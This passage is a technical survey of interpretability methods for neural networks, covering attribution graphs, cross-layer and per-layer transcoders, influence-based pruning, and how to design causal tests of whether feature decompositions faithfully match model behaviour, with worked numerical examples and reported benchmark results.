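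For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence, perhaps because it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

The part of an edge weight that comes from the direct path through the residual stream is called a virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues had difficulty mapping the whole model from these weights because many of the largest ones connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. These connections probably have no effect on the model's behavior.

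### Influence and pruning in a small graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the analyst has to discard most of them. Suppose a graph has an embedding $e$, an error node $r$, two features $f$ and $g$, and a logit $y$, with no biases. Feature $f$ has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to $g$, so the edge from $f$ to $g$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Feature $g$ has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 to $y$, so the edge from $g$ to $y$ is $4 \times 2 = 8$.

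| Edges into | from $e$ | from $r$ | from $f$ | from $g$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| $g$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 |
| $y$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide each row by its total. Leaving out the empty rows and column, this gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

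The strength of a path is the product of its entries in $A$. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The embedding's direct edge to the logit has strength 0.1, its path through $g$ has strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its path through $f$ and then $g$ has strength 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2. These add up to an influence of 0.7. The other nodes' influences are 0.3 for $r$, 0.2 for $f$ and 0.8 for $g$.

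The embedding's 0.7 is also the graph's replacement score, which is the share of influence that starts at the input rather than at an error. The completeness score, 0.85 here, is more lenient. It is the share of each node's immediate input that does not come from errors, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence.

Influence measures importance and doesn't divide the logit among the nodes. The error node lowers the logit by 1 directly and raises it by 2 through $g$, so with the signs kept it contributes 1 of the logit's 8, and the embedding contributes the other 7. Influence counts both routes as positive, so it gives the error node 30%.

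To prune the graph, we rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they reach a chosen share of the total. Nodes $g$, $e$, $r$ and $f$ have 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of the influence, so a threshold of 90% removes $f$. This also breaks the path from $e$ through $f$. If we count the removed node as an error, the replacement score falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

Ameisen and colleagues use hand-chosen thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, which typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In one example, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236 and the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87.

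### How much of the model the features capture

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. When its features replaced all the MLPs, without error correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7% with 235 active features.

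Other replacement models have exceeded 50%. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59% with 79 active features. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement, but it measured this on its own task prompts, which may have been much easier to predict.

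Ameisen and colleagues also compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, using 10 million features each:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder have nearly equal completeness scores, so they miss about the same amount at a single step. The large gap in their replacement scores seems to come from the number of steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%, and if each step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. These estimates are close to both replacement scores, but they are rough because the path lengths and the scores come from example graphs for different prompts. Cross-layer features may therefore help mainly by shortening the explanation.

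On a vision transformer, however, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two kinds of transcoder very similar. Both worked well in late layers but got worse when they replaced every layer for every token.

Circuit tracing also works on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which has separate MLPs for text and image positions. The transcoders also need the current denoising step as an input. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

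Each of Mazur and colleagues' graphs explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, and takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100. They used the graphs to counteract the model's tendency to give objects their usual colours. With the same number of features, changing those the graph identified worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time.

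### Do cross-layer features skip steps?

A shorter explanation is better only if the model really takes fewer steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it may not. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph removes this repetition by collapsing them into features in layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

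*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective encourages such omissions, and demonstrates it in a toy network, which its authors first described on the forum LessWrong. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and tests whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

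Each pair that differs makes one of these neurons output 1. The second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The first-layer features of a per-layer transcoder can't write to the second layer's output, and the per-layer transcoder learned the real second step.

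The shortcut incurs a lower sparsity penalty because the penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If each vector has length 1, a feature that writes to $n$ layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt n$, whereas $n$ separate features have a total length of $n$. For two layers, these lengths are about 1.41 and 2.

One reply is that a lookup table with the right outputs is good enough, and that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. In the toy network, it does. One way to build the lookup feature for $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$ is

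$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-2)$$

with the signs changed for the other three cases. If all four inputs shrink to three quarters of their size, the real network outputs 0 and the lookup table outputs 0.5. If we leave the inputs alone and ablate the first-layer neuron that detects the difference between $a$ and $b$, the real output falls from 1 to 0. The lookup table predicts no change, because it reads only the inputs.

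It is harder to tell whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods produced different graphs of how the model recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph also included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model does seem to use them.

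Goodfire's replication gives less clear evidence for the same conclusion. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small must output a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that help it do this for a wide range of starting years. Some of the cross-layer features worked only for a narrow range, and one only for the year 11. But on ordinary text, that feature was active in a wider range of contexts.

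The simplest proposed fix is to penalise the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $n$ layers grows as $n$. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Another proposed fix is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within that range.

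We can't use the usual scores to judge whether a fix works. In the toy network, the lookup table leaves no reconstruction error, so its replacement score is perfect. Skipping steps also shortens the paths along which errors accumulate. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which changes how a transcoder allocates its active features across layers, evaluates circuits with the replacement and completeness scores, but better scores would not show that the transcoder skips fewer steps.

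### Training for the mechanism

Per-layer transcoders prevent skipping between layers, but they can still misrepresent a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. When 5% of the training data was one repeated point, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that point. This is sparser because one feature is active on it instead of three.

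The feature also produces wrong attributions. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes the result to all three outputs. On the repeated point it correctly outputs 1, but the graph attributes the first output equally to all three inputs. Setting $x_2$ to zero makes both the feature and the first output zero, whereas in the real layer the first output depends only on $x_1$.

Olah removed the feature by adding a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real layer. He calls these results preliminary. He doesn't think the two Jacobians should match perfectly, because some of a real layer's Jacobian may be a side effect of spreading features over shared neurons.

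In language models, most of the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's may come from features that copy individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders and found that such copies account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone produced the same similarity, while all the other features together produced 0.05. The other features also tended to change when training started from a different random seed. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers resembled neurons least. This is consistent with the concern about skipped steps, but Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the result as preliminary.

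They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the output. This replacement predicted the model's output distribution better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting behaviour. This supports using the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues do. But transcoders were much better at isolating specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was.

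*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains the replacement to work with the original layers. Its sparse features make a base model behave like a reasoning model, and an extra loss term, the bridging loss, helps mixtures of adapted and original layers predict the right output. Without this term, predictions were much worse when only some layers were replaced, even though the hidden states still matched closely, so accurate activations alone are not enough to make a layer interchangeable with its replacement.

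In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, instead of training an imitation of the MLP layers. Each simple matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. The training aims for a split in which any given input needs only a few of these pieces. The output should stay nearly the same when the others are partly or completely removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search selects to do the most damage.

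Bushnaq and colleagues' method builds a form of ablation test into training. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than they got from per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the parameter count of GPT-2 small.

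## Designing a causal test of the decomposition

A causal test compares two numbers: the change in the target that the contributions predict for an intervention, and the change that the intervention causes in the unfrozen model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that for every intervention in a chosen family

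$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the measured change, $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the model's training covered the kind of state that the intervention creates. Otherwise the response may only show how the model behaves in situations it never meets.

The validity condition is hard to meet. Madsen and colleagues meet it for tokens by training their own model on text with masked tokens, so a missing token is a normal input. Llama's training did not include setting one attention head to its value from another prompt. For most models, the analyst can only try to keep activations close to ones the model normally produces.

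### Matching the test to the claim

Direct logit attribution predicts direct effects, so an ablation that lets all later layers recompute tests a claim the method doesn't make. Path patching changes only chosen routes through the model. Wang and colleagues used it to measure the effect of one head on a receiver, such as a later head's queries or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations.
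2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Save the value that the receiver would take.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that value, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect when the receiver is the final stream. But they recompute the MLPs and LayerNorm in step 2, so this effect includes routes through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. A test of direct logit attribution has to freeze the MLPs too.

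Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy every part of the network that feeds more than one other part, until each path has its own copy of the input. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ with skip connections, this gives

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Suppose they are all 1, $f_0$ halves its input, and $f_1$ squares its input. The output is then 1 + 0.5 + 2.25 = 3.75.

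| What we set to zero | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ (the direct path from $f_0$) | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ (the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$) | 1.25 |
| The whole output of $f_0$ | 1.75 |

Direct logit attribution gives $f_0$ a contribution of 0.5, which is correct for the first row and far too low for the last. Scores from a backward pass, such as those of RelP and Layer-wise Target Propagation, include indirect routes, so they should be compared with activation patching that lets the later layers recompute.

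The number of copies grows exponentially with depth, so testing individual paths is often impractical. Patching edges, which changes what one component passes to one other component, takes less compute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend testing edges if the explanation consists of edges, and intervening only at particular tokens if the explanation specifies them. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the specified tokens, the median recovery was well over 100%.

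The effect of an intervention also has to be measured on the same output that was attributed. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a sentiment classifier on features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and attributed its output to those features. But they measured interventions by the language model's own logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful", so some of the disagreement they found may come from differences between the classifier and the model. Their attributions were for the last token, and changing the features only there gave better agreement on the size of effects than changing them at every token.

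### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation must replace the original output $a$ with some other value $\tilde a$. As in RelP, a linear decomposition predicts that this causes a change of $(\tilde a - a)\cdot t$, where $t$ is the coefficient vector from the backward pass. The table shows two invented heads, with all values computed using the same $t$.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution on this prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 |
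| Contribution of its average output | 2.9 | 0 |
| Contribution of its output on a second prompt | 3.1 | −1.0 |
| Predicted change with zero | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Predicted change with the average | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Predicted change with the second prompt | +0.1 | −2.0 |

Head A writes nearly the same thing on every prompt, so mean ablation would barely change the output. If we compared that change with the head's contribution of 3.0, the decomposition would look badly wrong even if it were accurate. We must therefore measure the contributions from the same baseline as the intervention.

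Any of these replacements can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Zero may be far from anything the head writes. An average may not match any real output either. For example, if a head writes +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which it never writes. A value from a second prompt is a real output, but the rest of the model is still processing the first prompt, so one head may signal that "John" occurred twice while another signals that it didn't.

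In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take replacement values from a second prompt, so that each component takes only values it would actually produce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation, arguing that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps, so a circuit that still works under mean ablation is unlikely to be overrated. It also reports that patching made good scores easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits. The argument for mean ablation works when a test keeps a circuit and checks whether the model still succeeds, but when a test removes a component and measures the damage, an unnatural state can make the component look more important than it is.

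The choice of replacement also determines what counts as part of the mechanism. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads uses only the position information in its input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this input with one from another prompt has no effect, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the position information, and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because the first replacement tests only for information that varies between prompts, while the second also tests for information that stays constant. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to study only the choice between names.

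Scores can differ a lot depending on the replacement values. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same 26-head IOI circuit with three kinds of replacement. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit scored 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with values from a second prompt, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's. A score therefore means little unless the replacement is reported with it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures their effects under removal and under patching in both directions. This is a sensible precaution when no replacement is clearly best.

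### Choosing what stays frozen

The more of the model we hold fixed during the intervention, the fewer ways the prediction can fail.

| What recomputes after the change | What can make the prediction fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Programming errors |
| The final normalisation | Changes in the final $\sigma$ |
| All normalisations and MLPs | Also the linearised MLPs and earlier normalisations |
| Everything | Also changes in attention, including compensation by later heads |

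When everything is frozen, a direct effect equals the direct logit attribution by definition, so their agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. Running the rows in order is still useful for a method that predicts total effects, because the first row with a large error indicates which linearisation caused it.

Work on attribution graphs contains a less obvious example of a test that can hardly fail. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during interventions. In the small graph from the section on transcoders, feature $f$ has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to feature $g$, which has a weight of 2 to the logit. Changing $f$ from 2 to −2 changes the stream by a known multiple of $f$'s decoder vector, and we measure the input to $g$ by taking the dot product of the stream with $g$'s encoder vector. The input to $g$ must therefore fall by 4 × 0.5 = 2.

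Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The graph also predicts that the logit falls by 2 × 2 = 4. This prediction can fail because it depends on how the real MLPs respond. In longer chains too, only the effects beyond the first edge test the graph.

When a feature writes to several layers, adding its decoder vectors at each one during a run could count its effect twice, because what it writes at layer 3 may be a consequence of what it wrote at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs once from the original activations, and hold the outputs at those values, so that only the layers after the range can respond.

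The choice of range matters because knock-on effects inside it disappear. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" mostly act through later features in layer 13 and beyond. If the graph is right, the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extends further. This is a stricter test than checking only that the logit falls. A range that covers every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so it would not test how the model responds.

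Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes the knock-on effects. But it encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it is more precise.

Constrained patching still lets the analyst choose the layer range and the size of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually choose the range with the largest effect, and often set features to negative multiples of their activations instead of zero. One group of features had only a minor effect at a multiple of −1 but a visible one at −5. Choosing settings for their large effects biases the test towards confirming the prediction, so it would be safer to choose them on one set of prompts and test on another. The predicted effect also has to be scaled to the size of the intervention, since a multiple of −5 changes the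 activation by six times its original value.

### Scores based on keeping or removing pieces

Disruption and recovery curves test a ranking of tokens. Jantsch and colleagues replace the embeddings of the $K$ highest-ranked tokens with zeros and record the probability of the correct next token as $K$ varies, which gives the disruption curve. For the recovery curve, they replace all the tokens except those $K$. A good ranking gives a low disruption curve and a high recovery curve. On film reviews, they replace only tokens in the review and leave the rest of the prompt intact, so that the model doesn't receive a broken sentence just before its answer.

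Only the difference between the areas under the recovery and disruption curves shows how good a ranking is. The recovery area can be high even for a random ranking, which scored 85.9 for recovery and 84.4 for disruption on the film reviews, a difference of 1.5. The tests also use zero embeddings, which are unlike any real token, so they don't meet the validity condition for ordinary models.

For sets of components, the usual score is circuit faithfulness. In the notation of Mueller and colleagues,

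$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If these give 4, 3.4 and 1 respectively, the circuit's score is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

We can also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, which should then score close to 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses accuracy for this second test and calls it necessity or completeness. This completeness differs from the completeness of a sum. If the rest scores 0.5, for example, the circuit may be sufficient for the task but not the only mechanism for it.

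Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness both to find the components that help with a task and to find all those that affect it in either direction. They propose a score for each aim, averaged over circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under $f$, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between $f$ and 1. A circuit with $f = 1.5$ improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, which is closer to the aim of a signed decomposition.

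*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the CMD can penalise correct attributions. For example, if a method gives the Negative Name Movers large negative scores and selects by absolute size, it will include them in even a small circuit, which lowers $f$ and raises the CMD. The objection is strongest for small circuits, since a large circuit must include these heads to match the full model.

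Averages can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5 = 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave the IOI circuit much higher scores than dividing the averages. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

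A score can also look good because the comparison is too easy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that when the target is the loss, replacing the whole input of a confident model raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly 100% of the effect. They suggest comparing with the loss from a uniform guess instead.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different criticism, that a high average can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit's answer matched GPT-2 small's on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model is rarely wrong on this task, so these mismatches barely affect the average. Near-ties are easier to flip, but that does not fully explain the gap on IOI, which persisted when they compared right and wrong answers with similar margins. Restoring omitted heads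 at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had therefore left out computations that affect the model's output. A test should measure agreement with that output, including the mistakes, and not only success on the task.

### Comparing predicted and measured effects

A decomposition gives every component a number, so the most direct test is to intervene on one component at a time and compare the predicted change with the measured one. The result still depends on how that comparison is scored, as the following two invented methods show.

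| Component | Measured fall | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

| Score | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Correct signs | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Overlap of the top two | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average error | 1.15 | 0.23 |

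Method X ranks the components perfectly but predicts only half of each effect, as the half rule often does for small pieces. Method Y gets the sizes nearly right but reverses the order of three similar components. With a tolerance of 0.5, Y meets the agreement condition and X doesn't, although X would be better for choosing which component to remove first. Neither problem is visible in the ordinary correlation. Fitting a line to measured effects plotted against predicted ones would reveal X's error, because the slope would be 2 instead of 1.

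In practice, scores can also track the size of effects better than their direction, or the reverse. In one of Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparisons, the SHAP scores, which are based on Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's raw weights had correlations of 0.10 with size and 0.41 with direction. A test that uses only absolute values would have missed the one clear success of the raw weights. Unsigned scores, such as the influence scores of attribution graphs, can't be tested for direction.

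### Baselines a decomposition should beat

Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so the damage from a high-ranking set needs a comparison. Li and Subramani use random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. Matching the types matters because MLPs are only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. They define necessity as

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

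Random sets are easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size. A circuit for another task is a harder comparison. When Li and Subramani selected heads and MLPs by integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the task.

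Activation size is another useful baseline. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, so a method can do well just by identifying which features are active. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores for each sentence predicted the size of effects much better than scores averaged over sentences, but this advantage disappeared when they compared only active features. Ameisen and colleagues compare influence in their graphs with both activation size and direct edges to the logit.

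Agreement with another attribution method can't replace an intervention as a test of the decomposition. Three of the methods Xie and Al-Moubayed tested correlated at 0.42–0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects.

If the analyst searched many components for a good set, the comparison should repeat that search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats its whole selection procedure under the null hypothesis that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. This shows how good a result the search could find by chance.

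### A short protocol

1. Write down the target, the pieces, the token positions and whether the contributions are direct or total effects. Set aside test prompts, including some that the model gets wrong.
2. Choose a replacement value and calculate the predicted changes from that baseline. Save the predictions before running any interventions.
3. Apply the changes in the frozen network first, to rule out programming errors.
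4. Apply them in the real model. For direct effects, let only the final normalisation recompute. For total effects, unfreeze the normalisations and MLPs first and then attention.
5. Test components from the whole range of predictions, including some with a predicted effect of zero. Otherwise the test can't find heads that the method has missed. Then test groups, since components may interact.
6. Report the average error, the slope, the share of correct signs, the rank correlation and the overlap of the top components. Show how much they vary between prompts.
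7. Calculate the ranking scores for a random order and for components ordered by the length of their output vectors. Compare groups with random groups that contain the same number of heads and MLPs.
8. Repeat the test with a second replacement value, recalculating the predictions. If the conclusion changes, state which replacement it depends on.

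## How well decompositions have matched interventions

The correlations that researchers have reported between predicted and measured effects range from nearly 1 to clearly below zero. A correlation can be low even when the decomposition hasn't failed, either because the intervention measured a different kind of effect from the one the method predicts, or because the statistic is unsuitable for judging predictions that are in fact good.

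### Estimates of patching effects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP and attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They correlated each method's estimates with the actual effects of patching on the logit difference. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

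That is the paper's most extreme result. Across all eight models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, RelP raised the average correlation from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs and from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream. The gain for attention outputs was smaller, from 0.82 to 0.91, because attribution patching already worked well there in six of the eight models. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was slightly better than RelP, at 0.979 compared with 0.962.

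RelP did worst on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, with correlations of 0.55 for the residual stream, 0.57 for attention and 0.62 for MLPs. Its estimates therefore account for only roughly 30–40% of the variation in the patching effects (the squared correlations). On Qwen2-0.5B, from the same family, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.98. A single large model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

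These correlations also don't show whether the estimates are the right size. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the half rule for the Qwen2 and Gemma models, so even a correlation of 0.98 is possible when all the estimates are far too small.

RelP also identified circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". On 100 held-out examples, the circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes much more computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

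Jantsch and colleagues used Layer-wise Target Propagation to score all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 IOI prompts, and found a correlation of 0.80 between these scores and the effects of patching each head. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, but 0.905 among the heads with a real effect, and the scores for those heads all had the correct sign.

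Jantsch and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that about 900 heads have almost no effect, so small amounts of noise determine their order. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a method ranked the other 124 heads perfectly but put the 900 in random order. The rank correlation would be about

$$1 - \left(\frac{900}{1024}\right)^3 \approx 0.32$$

so 0.39 is no sign of failure.

The 0.905 is less impressive than it looks, for a similar reason. If half of the effective heads raise the target and half lower it, a method that gets every sign right but orders the heads randomly within each half already scores 0.75. Choosing heads by their measured effect also leaves out heads with a high score but no effect. The top-20 comparison does include them, and six of the 20 didn't match.

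To test attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects with each feature's influence on the output in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Because influence is unsigned, this tests only whether the graph identifies the features with the largest effects.

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features and compared how later activations changed in the real model and in the replacement model. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the errors compounded with each further layer. The graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for nearby layers than for an early feature's effect on the output.

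### Tests that remove tokens or components

Hong and colleagues tested their method, DePass, on Llama-2-13B-chat with factual statements and IOI prompts. Deleting the tokens DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the right answer considerably more than deleting those chosen by gradients or attention. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods performed about equally well.

Another experiment tested DePass by giving a model false information along with a factual question. A trained linear classifier detected untruthful activations, DePass traced them to the tokens responsible, and those tokens were masked. The false information lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 10.2%, and the masking raised it to 43.1%. TACS, an earlier method that assesses each token by its own activations, raised it only to 25.7%. DePass beat TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and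 dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

When Jantsch and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat a random ranking on factual statements and reading comprehension but did worse than random on film reviews. The difference between its recovery and disruption areas was 16.3 on factual statements (8.6 for a random ranking), 59.2 on reading comprehension (1.8 for random) and −15.8 on film reviews (1.5 for random). Layer-wise Target Propagation scored 30.2 on the film reviews. DePass also fell below random on the reviews with Llama-2-7B-chat.

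Almost all of the shortfall on Llama-3.1 came from recovery. Keeping the tokens that DePass ranked highest preserved the answer less well than keeping random tokens, with areas of 69.7 and 85.9 respectively. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that the other methods lose evidence that is spread over many words. This could explain a score close to random, but not one far below it.

The softmax in DePass may be part of the problem, because its shares are never negative and many reviews contain both praise and criticism. The interventions also differed. Hong and colleagues deleted tokens, while Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros. Running both interventions on the same model and reviews would show how much the choice of intervention matters.

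The ranking of the two methods also depends on the model. On factual statements with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DePass scored 20.5 and Layer-wise Target Propagation scored 15.8, even though Jantsch and colleagues ran the test.

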